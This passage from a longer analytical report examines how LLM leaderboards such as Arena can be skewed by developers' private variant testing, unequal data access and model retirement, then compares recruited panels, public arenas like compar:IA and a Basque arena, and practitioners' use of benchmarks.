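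LMArena added that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised that a future version would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. A small laboratory that read the earlier rules might not have known this, so developers may not have used the right to submit equally, even if they all had it.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

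Suppose a company makes several variants of a model, each with a true score of 1,200. A test with a limited number of votes will usually be slightly off. For simplicity, assume each test is equally likely to come out 10 points too low or 10 points too high.

1. With one variant, the company gets 1,190 or 1,210. Over many launches the average is 1,200, which is correct.
2. With two variants, there are four equally likely pairs of results. Three of them contain at least one 1,210, so the better score averages 1,205.
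3. With five variants, all five scores come out low only once in 32 times. The best score averages 1,209.4.

A company that publishes only the best of five test scores gains points without improving anything. The usual error bars do not correct for this because they describe the uncertainty of a single test, not the effect of choosing the luckiest result.

Real errors follow a bell curve, so the excess keeps growing as the company adds variants. Its size also depends on the number of votes. In an even contest, a win rate based on n decisive votes has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, or about 347/√n points on Arena's scale. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows the average excess of the best score when all variants are equally good, the opponents' scores are known and there are no tie votes.

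| Equal variants tested | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which fall to about 12 if a third of votes are ties. The company called such boosts minimal, but the top ten spans only 26 points, so an 11-point boost could move a model several places.

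The company also argued that the excess disappears as new visitors vote. If Arena pools old and new votes, the remaining excess is proportional to the test period's share of all votes. An excess of 14 points from 3,000 test votes would fall to about 7 points after 3,000 new votes and 1.4 points after 27,000.

A lead won by the best of several variants needs less correction when the variants are similar. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies static benchmarks, where every variant answers the same questions, so a lucky choice of questions helps all of them. In the paper's illustrations, a lead won by the best of 27 such variants needs the same correction as one won by the best of 5 to 19 independent variants. On Arena, the variants get different prompts and different visitors, so chance affects their scores more independently and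 similarity probably reduces the correction less.

Selection is only one reason to doubt a small lead. Yang and Chen audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on static benchmarks, and found that 391 of 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants.

### The simulation and the live submissions

Much of the argument over *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerned a simulation that produced far larger gains. The team drew the variants' scores from a distribution centred on 1,200 and recorded how the highest score rose with the number of variants. The paper's summary of the results gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 from twenty. If the scores follow a bell curve, these figures require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so they cannot come from the same simulation.

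LMArena objected that the team had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the plot was unrelated to Arena's data. This is a good objection to the size of the effect, but not to its direction. In another simulation, a weaker model family overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the rival developer could submit only one.

In March 2025, the team submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, to the real site without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the error ranges overlapped.

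Both sides are right about this result. The scores had error ranges of about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who is allowed to choose which score to publish can benefit from that noise, since picking the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

The team also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

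When variants really differ, choosing the one with the best result raises the score partly because voters like that variant more and partly through luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each test adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. The best result will be about 45 points above the variants' average, with about 36 of those points due to voters' preference and about 9 due to luck. Fresh votes will remove only the points due to luck.

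LMArena was referring to this real difference when it argued that any large boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This helps developers whose customers resemble Arena's visitors. But the chosen variant is better only by the standards of these voters, who may favor longer answers or neater lists. A developer that knows it can test 27 variants also has an advantage over an equally capable one that submits its first choice, and collecting more votes will not remove that advantage.

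### Llama 4

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, recounts that the Llama 4 model that had done so well on Arena was not the one Meta released, and that Arena then issued what Willison calls a "pseudo-apology". Someone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking would have received a model that those voters had not judged. Collecting more votes would not have solved this, because it would only have made the other model's score more precise.

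Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a public score before launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The developer must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. Arena relies on the developer's word at first, but if the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the score until it can test the right one.

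### Who receives the prompts

Every battle also sends a prompt to two models, and a developer that runs its own model can keep the prompts it receives. The audit estimated each developer's share of these prompts from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models together had 8.9%.

LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the team of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's open-weight and open-source categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. The imbalance is smaller per model than per company. The 119 proprietary models averaged about 0.52% of battles each, compared with 0.36% for open-weight models and 0.22% for open-source ones.

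Some models appeared much more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one unreleased Google model each appeared in 34% of the battles the script recorded, while the busiest model from Reka, a small company, reached 3.3%. Each daily sample contained 100 to about 200 battles, so picking each company's highest day exaggerates how often its models appeared, just as picking the best variant exaggerates a score. But a tenfold gap is far too large to be chance. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

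Hosting also affects how much data a developer gets. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to that model. According to the audit, developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often get only public data, or had to ask Arena for 20% of the conversations involving their models.

Old prompts are useful to a developer only if future ones resemble them. In the conversations sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Memorising one month's prompts would therefore help with only a small part of the next month's, but a developer could still learn what kinds of question visitors ask and what kinds of answer they like.

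### Training on Arena data

The team tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from Arena. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

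| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a static benchmark with no human votes, so the experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself. The improvement would have been worth about 200 Arena points if voters had agreed with GPT-4o, but the team did not test the three versions with voters.

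The authors conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to Arena and do not carry over to general ability. The evidence for this is thin, because MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can become much better at writing letters or explaining code without learning more chemistry. The Arena examples may have been good training for open-ended conversation of any kind.

To separate the two explanations, one would need to test the same three versions on open-ended prompts from people who do not use Arena. If the gain disappeared there, it would have come from fitting Arena's visitors. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts without improving results on a test of knowledge.

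### Models that disappeared

The audit classed 205 of the leaderboard's 243 models as "silently deprecated", meaning Arena had almost stopped showing them without announcing it. Arena's code officially listed 47 as retired. Those figures add up to 252, so at least nine models must be in both groups. Arena had therefore announced some of the withdrawals that the paper calls silent.

The team argues that withdrawals hit open models hardest. Withdrawals affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight ones and 89% of open-source ones, a modest difference. The team also reports that 64% of the silently withdrawn models were open. That would be 131 models, but they counted only 124 open models in total. The three withdrawal rates imply that about 53% of the withdrawn models were open, close to open models' 51% share of the whole leaderboard.

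Withdrawing a model can distort the scores of those that remain, because its past results stay in the calculation while the prompts change. According to the audit, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but was withdrawn early would have had little chance to show it, and its wins and losses in English would still count, so the opponents that beat it would keep the benefit to their scores.

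The team simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the model that did worse on the first kind was withdrawn halfway through, just as the second kind became common, all four models ended up in a different order than if it had stayed in. Such an extreme reversal makes the problem easy to see, but the simulation cannot show how much withdrawals have changed Arena's actual ranking.

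Withdrawals could also break the chain of match-ups that the Bradley–Terry model needs. The team demonstrated the resulting errors with seven invented models. They warned that Arena's record of match-ups could become disconnected in the same way, but did not show that it had.

### The five recommendations and the rules of 2026

The audit ended with five recommendations. The policy that Arena published a year later adopts one of them outright and parts of others.

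| What the audit recommended | What Arena's policy provides |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results alone and may withdraw an unreleased model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes and publishes the score. |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Every developer may test several, within the limits of Arena's system. |
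| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model for reasons such as age, price or lost access, with no quotas by type. |
| Show the pairs with the least certain results more often | Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of all models retired from battle mode. |

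Up to 80% of battles can still include an unreleased model, because only 20% must be between public models. Every battle must also include at least one public model. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developers to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants still receives more conversations.

Arena now treats the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough visitors have voted on the released model. In 2025, LMArena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to wait for 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers every model tested anonymously, but it sets no minimum number of votes and leaves unclear whether votes from the test still count. Counting only votes cast after release would remove all the luck carried over from the test.

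Arena's reweighting of the votes answers the statistical complaint about unequal sampling, but it does not change how many prompts each developer receives.

No rule requires Arena to publish how many variants a developer tried. A high score means more if all the variants did well than if only one of twenty-one did. In 2025, Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants tried and the scores of the unreleased ones. Arena's first reply disappointed Willison because it did not address this point, stressing instead that Arena publishes only the released model's score.

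The number alone would not be enough, because a developer can use the first results to design the next variants. Yang and Chen suggest that developers also give the leaderboard a record showing that they fixed their candidates before seeing any results. They also mention choosing the winner on one set of data and scoring it on another, which Arena could do by counting only votes cast after release.

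### What can be repeated after 30 days

A developer must keep a newly launched model available for at least 30 days, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard. This prevents a company from collecting a high score and withdrawing the model the following week. But 30 days is very short for replication. A researcher who reads about a surprising result in the second month may find that the model is no longer publicly available.

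Once a developer shuts a model down, nobody can run new prompts through it. LMSYS could retest the older version of GPT-4 in 2023 only because OpenAI still offered it. For a model that is gone, an outsider can recompute the old score from whatever votes Arena has released, or show saved answers to new judges. Saved answers are enough to test whether other people share the original voters' preferences, but not whether the model would do as well on other questions.

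Thirty days is a minimum, and many models stay available for much longer. After Arena retires a model, researchers can still access it directly and run a separate comparison unless the developer has withdrawn it too. Open-weight models are the safest choice for repeating a comparison, because anyone who has kept a copy can run the same model years later. A team that plans to repeat a comparison with a hosted model should save all the prompts and answers in the first month.

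### Who pays for the leaderboard

Arena has become a large business since the audit appeared. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses its visitors' feedback to give developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure.

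*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the October funding round valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. In its announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was taking on this role.

Arena has a potential conflict of interest because some of the companies it ranks are also its customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had already objected that commercial developers seemed to benefit most from feedback that volunteers gave for free. Arena now sells analyses of that feedback as well. The market research firm Sacra infers from the speed of Arena's growth that its early income came from a few large customers, mostly leading AI laboratories and big enterprises. If so, losing one of them could be expensive.

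None of this is evidence that a developer can buy a better score. Visitors vote without knowing which model is which, and paying Arena does not change what they prefer. A conflict of interest would more plausibly affect Arena's discretionary decisions, such as which developers may test more private variants, which models count as leading and so get extra battles, and which models to retire.

Arena's pricing adds to the concern because, according to Sacra, it charges customers more as the number of battles, votes and prompts in their evaluations rises. If those evaluations include tests of unreleased variants, the audit's recommended cap would reduce Arena's income. Arena could make its neutrality easier to check by publishing the number of private tests for each developer and naming the ranked developers that pay it, but its April 2026 policy requires neither.

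## Recruited panels and public arenas: whose preferences are counted

Arena's voters are people who found the site and chose to spend time there, and better rules for testing and retiring models would not change that. To hear from others, an evaluator can pay a panel chosen to resemble the population, or open a new arena for a community that Arena mostly misses, such as people who talk to chatbots in French or Basque.

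### A panel with 22 groups

Petrova and colleagues ran HUMAINE through Prolific, using a panel of 23,404 people to compare 28 models. They aimed to fill 22 groups across the United States and Britain. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups. The United States also had groups for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and Britain had groups for supporters of five parties. The groups overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

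Each side-by-side conversation had to last at least three turns, and the median was six. Participants then answered five questions. Four asked which model was better at the task, at communicating, at keeping the conversation flowing, and on trust, ethics and safety, and the fifth asked for an overall winner. The 119,890 answers come from 23,978 comparisons, so nearly everyone judged only one pair of models. A separate model checked for lazy messages and warned the people who sent them. Those who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample, had to leave.

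The four specific questions came from a pilot in which 514 Americans rated models in 30 ways after six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals. Many of the 30 ratings rose and fell together. Ratings of how well a model did the task and how well it reasoned were so closely linked that the team could not separate them. The halo effect would produce this pattern. The team merged the ratings into four broad qualities, but a model may still rank well on several of them because raters formed one good general impression of it.

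### How weighting to the census works

Recruiting for each group separately over-represents small groups in the total, so the results need weighting. For example, if 70% of the population is under 55 but a panel has 1,000 people under 55 and 1,000 aged 55 or over, the older group is 30% of the population but half of the unweighted total.

| | Under 55 | 55 and over | Overall share preferring model A |
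|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer model A to model B | 56% | 40% | |
| Share of the panel | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Share of the population | 70% | 30% | 51.2% |

The plain average is 0.5 × 56 + 0.5 × 40, or 48%, so B wins. With the same preferences, the weighted average is 0.7 × 56 + 0.3 × 40, or 51.2%, so A wins.

Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more on some people's answers than on others'. The 2,000 judgements in this example give a result about as precise as 1,720 equally weighted ones would. If the panel had 1,900 younger people and only 100 older ones, that figure would fall to about 860. Recruiting enough older people at the start is therefore better than correcting an unbalanced sample afterwards.

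HUMAINE applies the weights to the models' scores instead of the shares of votes. Its version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives ties a probability of their own, estimates a baseline score for each model and an adjustment for each group. The final score is

score = baseline + (age + ethnicity + politics) / √3

where each term in the brackets is the average of that model's adjustments, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Petrova and colleagues describe all the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks which party people support, so the political weights must have another source.

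Adding the three terms assumes that age has the same effect on a Democrat's preferences as on a Republican's. The team checked this assumption only for tie rates. The largest departure was 8.5 percentage points, among British combinations of ethnicity and politics. Some of these combinations had very few observations (26 for Black supporters of Reform UK), and chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

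The weights also leave out gender, education and income, and they can't correct for who joins Prolific. A 70-year-old who takes paid online studies is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age, and giving this person's answers more weight doesn't make the answers more typical. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* calls the pool representative, but the weighting can support that claim for only a few characteristics.

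### Where the groups disagreed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models on overall preference, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. It also ranked first among the older age groups in both countries. Other models' positions depended more on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

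Mistral's Magistral Medium is the clearest example. It ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. A ranking dominated by young voters could therefore mislead a company building an assistant for pensioners.

Some of these shifts are probably chance. Within a group, each of the 28 models has about 130 to 190 comparisons on average, so its win rate is uncertain by roughly 8 percentage points either way. In the crowded lower half of the table, a few points can move a model several places. HUMAINE's statistical model reduces such shifts, but does not remove them, by pulling a group's scores towards the overall scores when the group has little data. Petrova and colleagues do not report how far ranks would move if the groups had identical tastes. But the ethnic and political groups were of similar size, and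 their ranks moved only about half as far. Chance could therefore explain much of their shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places, but probably not all of the 2.8.

Older people also chose ties more often (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%). Tie rates differed far more between questions, with ties making up 10% of answers on the overall winner and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. That leaves about 8,400 decisive answers on trust, ethics and safety, compared with about 21,600 on the overall winner.

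The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people no way to judge. More than 70% of conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport, technology and cooking. Someone who asks two models for a recipe learns little about how either would treat a user in distress. Petrova and colleagues suggest testing models separately on sensitive topics and high-stakes advice. Until such tests exist, a high overall rank is weak evidence that a model is safe.

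HUMAINE's three authors all work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so benefits if evaluators believe they need a balanced panel. According to Prolific's *Product Updates*, the company is now applying what it learned from HUMAINE to paid work for customers. However, the small shifts for ethnicity and politics do little to support the case for a balanced panel, and the team released its data for others to check.

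The published ranking also dates from 2025. Prolific adds new models, and Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place by about the turn of the year, but each addition means paying more people, at about £2.50 per decisive judgement. A paid panel will therefore tend to lag behind an open site with unpaid voters.

### compar:IA

France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened a public arena, compar:IA, in October 2024 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). French makes up 89% of its prompts, compared with only 1.5% of the conversations in a well-known LMSYS collection. The site exists mainly to teach people about chatbots and to give developers French training data, and its ranking came a year after it opened.

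Anyone can use compar:IA after ticking a box that allows reuse of their data. The site requires no account and does not pay its users. Much of its audience comes through teaching, including in workshops, schools and universities. PIX, a national service that tests digital skills, has built the site into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected this to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026.

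By 7 February 2026 compar:IA had received over 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. The team publishes the conversations, the votes and users' reactions to single messages under an open licence, so outsiders can check much more of its data than of Arena's. Before publication, a model checks each conversation for personal data, and the team withholds the conversations that seem to contain it, about 5%. Because their conversations may be published, people are reluctant to type in work documents or private problems, so the votes provide little evidence about professional use.

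Termignon and colleagues take the lack of rewards as a sign that the data reflect spontaneous interest. This is only partly convincing, because a pupil who uses the site for an exercise set by a teacher isn't doing so spontaneously. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics, which the team thinks may be due to use in schools.

Nobody can measure the pupils' share because, to protect privacy and keep the site easy to use, compar:IA does not record age, occupation, education or place of residence. The team acknowledges that it therefore cannot weight the votes or tell which kinds of people favour which models. If one in ten of the expected PIX students cast a single vote, they would add 150,000 votes, more than half of what the site collected in its first sixteen months. The ranking might then shift because the voters had become younger, and the team could not tell that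 this was the reason.

This gap in the data makes the first ranking, from November 2025, hard to interpret. A Mistral model beat those of Google and OpenAI, according to a headline cited by aivancity, a French school of technology and business. The votes were blind, so people could not simply have backed the French company. Mistral's models may have an advantage because they write better French, but the youth of compar:IA's voters could explain the result equally well. HUMAINE's young Americans also put a Mistral model first, and they were presumably not judging its French. The two studies tested different Mistral models, so the match may be a coincidence. Testing the age explanation would require knowing the ages of compar:IA's voters.

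compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes the site's ranking as "not intended to be an official recommendation" and as a record of users' subjective preferences, not of accuracy. The arena is now expanding to other languages, and compar:IA names Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark as pilot countries.

### Fourteen days in Basque

A much smaller community can also supply enough votes for an arena, at least for a short time. For *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of the Basque Country trained 18 versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in different ways to learn how best to teach a model Basque. They put these versions in an arena with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 14 days, about 1,680 people recorded 12,890 preferences, an average of nearly eight each.

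Participants judged content and language separately because some of the models wrote poor Basque. If the two judgments conflicted, they also said which answer was better overall. The team's largest model scored 1,083 for language, level with Claude (1,082) and close to GPT-4o (1,093). For content it scored 1,127, behind GPT-4o's 1,183. A single vote would have shown that the model was behind GPT-4o, but not that the gap was mostly in content.

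The experiment also shows why a community might want its own arena. Basque benchmarks matched the Basque voters' ranking of the models well, but average scores on English benchmarks had no significant correlation with it, and Spanish scores had none at all. This contrast is partly a product of the design, because training that improved a model's Basque often damaged its English and Spanish. Even so, English results would have been a poor guide for a Basque speaker choosing among these models.

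To attract people, the organisers offered prizes through a raffle, with numbers given for activity. This brought in volunteers, but also people who voted as fast as they could to win. The team used simple rules and manual checks to find and ban such users, and the instructions warned that anyone who failed control questions would lose their place in the raffle. Sainz and colleagues do not report how many people they banned, so it is hard to judge how much the prizes harmed the data. Any hurried voters who were not caught would mostly have pulled the models' scores closer together, as random votes do.

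Registration made policing easier because the organisers could link all of a person's votes and remove them. This is impossible on compar:IA, which identifies visitors only by a short-lived session number. Registration also recorded education and fluency. Most participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque very well or as natives. The arena therefore collected preferences from a community that other arenas miss, but mainly from its educated and fluent members. With known population shares, the team could have weighted the results for education, but it reported unweighted totals.

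### When groups want different models

An evaluator who knows who the judges are may find that different groups prefer different models. A weighted average of the groups' preferences is reasonable for a ministry that has to choose one model for everybody. Separate rankings suit a developer whose users mostly belong to one group, but each group needs its own judgements. Detecting a 55% preference between two models costs about £2,600, so covering three age groups would cost about £7,800 per pair. Dividing the groups further would eventually lead to a separate ranking for each individual.

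An average can also fail to produce a sensible winner. Suppose voters divide into three equal groups:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of voters prefer model A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever model is ranked first, most voters prefer one particular rival to it. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split in every match-up, although the actual split is two to one.

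A maximal lottery, an idea from the 1960s, picks a model at random instead of ranking the models. It sets the probabilities so that, on average, no rival would win more than half of the votes against the model it picks. In this example, each model has a one-third chance of being picked. Against A, the lottery would win half of the votes if it picked A, a third if it picked B and two-thirds if it picked C. These shares average exactly one half, and the same holds against B and C.

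Uneven majorities change the probabilities. If A beats B with 60% of the vote, B beats C with 70% and C beats A with 80%, the lottery picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. It picks B most often because A, the only model that beats B, does so narrowly. If one model beats every other, the lottery always picks that model. A copy of a model shares the original's probability, so a developer gains nothing by entering the same model twice.

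*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lottery based on pooled votes can still neglect a minority. In its invented example, 80% of English speakers prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The same share of Spanish speakers prefer A to B and B to C, but 80% of them prefer C to A. If English speakers cast 60% of the votes, A beats B with 80% of the pooled vote and C with 56%. The lottery then always picks A, even though 80% of Spanish speakers prefer C.

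The proposed alternative, a robust lottery, maximises the result for whichever group does worst. In this example it would pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It would win at least 40% of the vote in both groups against any single model. The guaranteed share of the vote rises from 20% to 40% among Spanish speakers and falls from 50% to 40% among English speakers. Whether that trade is good is a judgement about fairness that can't be made from the votes.

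Khalaf and colleagues tried this on released Arena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread it over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, results under the robust lottery were better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served. They found the same pattern in HUMAINE's data when they grouped people by ethnicity.

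The list of models that a lottery might pick is more useful as a shortlist for a particular group of users than as a set to switch between at random. A builder would rarely want a product that did the latter, since users would notice the changes in style. The method can also take a limit on cost into account.

The shortlist depends heavily on how the analyst defines the groups. A robust lottery can give a tiny group as much influence as a huge one, even though the smallest groups have the least reliable results. It also protects only the groups recorded in the data. Arena's released votes identify voters by language alone, so a lottery based on them could favour young voters in every language without anyone noticing. The test on HUMAINE grouped people by ethnicity, the characteristic on which the panel disagreed least, so grouping the same people by age would be a harder test.

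## Studies of people who choose models: what rankings leave out for them

Some researchers argue that benchmarking is more useful to people who make models than to people who must choose one. A developer that has just trained a model mostly wants to know whether it is better than the last one, and a general ranking shows this fairly directly. A company choosing a model for a hotel's booking assistant needs to know whether the model can change a reservation without double-booking a room, and has to guess how far the ranking applies to hotel guests.

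### The case against general benchmarks, and a reply

*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) describes two gaps between an evaluation and real use. There is a gap in context when the test does not resemble the situation in which people will use the model, and a gap in human requirements when it does not measure what those people need. In the paper's example, a model summarises old messages to help someone write a reply. This person also needs the summary to cover the important points and be easy to understand. A benchmark that compares a model's summary of a news article with a single reference summary has both gaps. Human raters can judge more of these qualities, but they cannot tell whether a summary helps with a reply if they know nothing about the reply.

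Arena votes reflect context better than requirements, because visitors write their own prompts but usually vote before using either answer.

Liao and Xiao accept that realistic evaluation costs money. They think a cheap test can be justified early in development to filter out weak candidates, but that an organisation releasing a model widely should not rely on cheap tests alone. They also answer the objection that a benchmark could measure general intelligence, as IQ tests do for people. Researchers validate tests for people by checking how well the scores predict later success, they reply, and a score without such evidence may mislead.

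Reiter, in *We need better LLM benchmarks*, imagines a woman called Susan who needs a model to summarise conversations between doctors and patients. Reiter knows of no benchmark for that task, and one popular summarisation test really measures whether a model can produce the first sentence of a news article. Susan could pick a model that does well on mathematics and general knowledge, but Reiter calls it very dangerous to assume that it will also summarise medical conversations well. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, offer people like Susan a tool that takes a description of a task and finds relevant questions in more than 20 benchmark suites. A user may discover, for example, that a poetry benchmark contains no haiku.

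Reiter complains in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that researchers concentrate on what is easy to measure. Models often upset patients with tactless answers, but no standard benchmark covers tact, so there is little interest in improving it or in building a benchmark for it. Reiter's criticisms concern automatic benchmarks, not Arena, but an Arena score would help Susan only if enough visitors asked for something similar.

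One argument for shared tests is that they are cheap and let everyone compare models on the same terms. *DICE* (2025) describes standardised benchmarks as serving both developers and users, since users often rely on them to choose a model. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) traces benchmarks back to tests whose original purpose was to help buyers compare computer hardware.

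A company can use a general ranking to shortlist models for its own tests, provided that the best models for its task are also near the top overall. Arena ranks 427 models, which make 90,951 possible pairs, and few companies could test more than a handful.

### What practitioners say they do

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score could rule a model out, but a good score was rarely enough to get it into a product. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark.

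The researchers were more willing to treat a higher score as success in itself. One said an academic paper will not get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy work also had to know whether the better model was good enough, so several built their own tests. These interviews support the claim that benchmarks suit researchers better, but they also support using benchmarks for a first selection.

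Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products with language models and found a similar pattern (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The products included a medical transcription system, a legal research tool and voice assistants for cars. At least six interviewees consulted benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model. None ran a full benchmark suite to evaluate the finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for their purpose.

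Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", in which they typed in requests and judged the answers by feel. These could be quite methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant, for example, ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud and scored each in a large spreadsheet. Seventeen also collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers.

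Even a realistic test may not show what to change. If the hotel assistant quotes the wrong price, the cause may be the model, the instructions the company wrote for it, or the search that fetched the price. Switching to a higher-ranked model would fix only the first. Van der Maden and colleagues call this difficulty the results-actionability gap.

Groups of 19, recruited partly through professional networks, can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. The same paper summarises a larger study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort. Microsoft has more resources than most companies, so small teams and a lack of money were not the only reasons for testing by hand.

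Some builders try to check published scores themselves. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that people who followed the officially recommended settings often got noticeably different results.

### Informal tests and the wording of a prompt

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% had tested models informally with their own prompts, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. Both figures are probably higher than among ordinary users, because people interested in testing models are more likely to answer such a survey. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the person's way of working (41%).

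The team then tested whether adapting a prompt to its user could change which model did better. They took 100 short programming problems and had a model rewrite them for four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A program checked whether the code in the answers worked, and then language models compared the answers from each user's point of view.

For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems. It won 77% on the versions written for a beginner and 6% on neutrally reworded versions. The team noticed that GPT-5.1 tended to give a brief solution unless the prompt called for more, while the smaller model explained its code like a tutor. The original problems therefore mostly tested which model's default style suited a beginner.

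This is weaker evidence about real people. The researchers invented the users, and when human judges compared answers to a few of the personalised prompts, their agreement with the model judges was too low to be conclusive. The result still suggests that someone trying out two models should write prompts the way the product's users would.

### Choosers and users in Amsterdam

The people who choose a model may also want different things than its users do. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Values to Benchmarks* while helping the City of Amsterdam compare models for work in Dutch. They interviewed 18 city employees, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technical staff did not know benchmarks such as MMLU and struggled to say what a score meant for their project. Some admitted that raw scores would tempt them to choose the top model over another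 that might work equally well in practice and suit the city's values better.

The team also asked a board of nine of the city's experts what mattered most, and seven answered. Six of them gave inclusion the highest possible rating, and five gave factual accuracy that rating. The team put similar questions to users of the city's internal chatbot, and 429 replied. These users put quality and factual accuracy first by a large margin, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the board had.

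Samson and colleagues suggest that users may not yet be aware of the wider risks. Alternatively, an employee who has to correct a wrong answer may have good reason to put accuracy first. None of the groups represented the residents who would receive letters written with a model's help.

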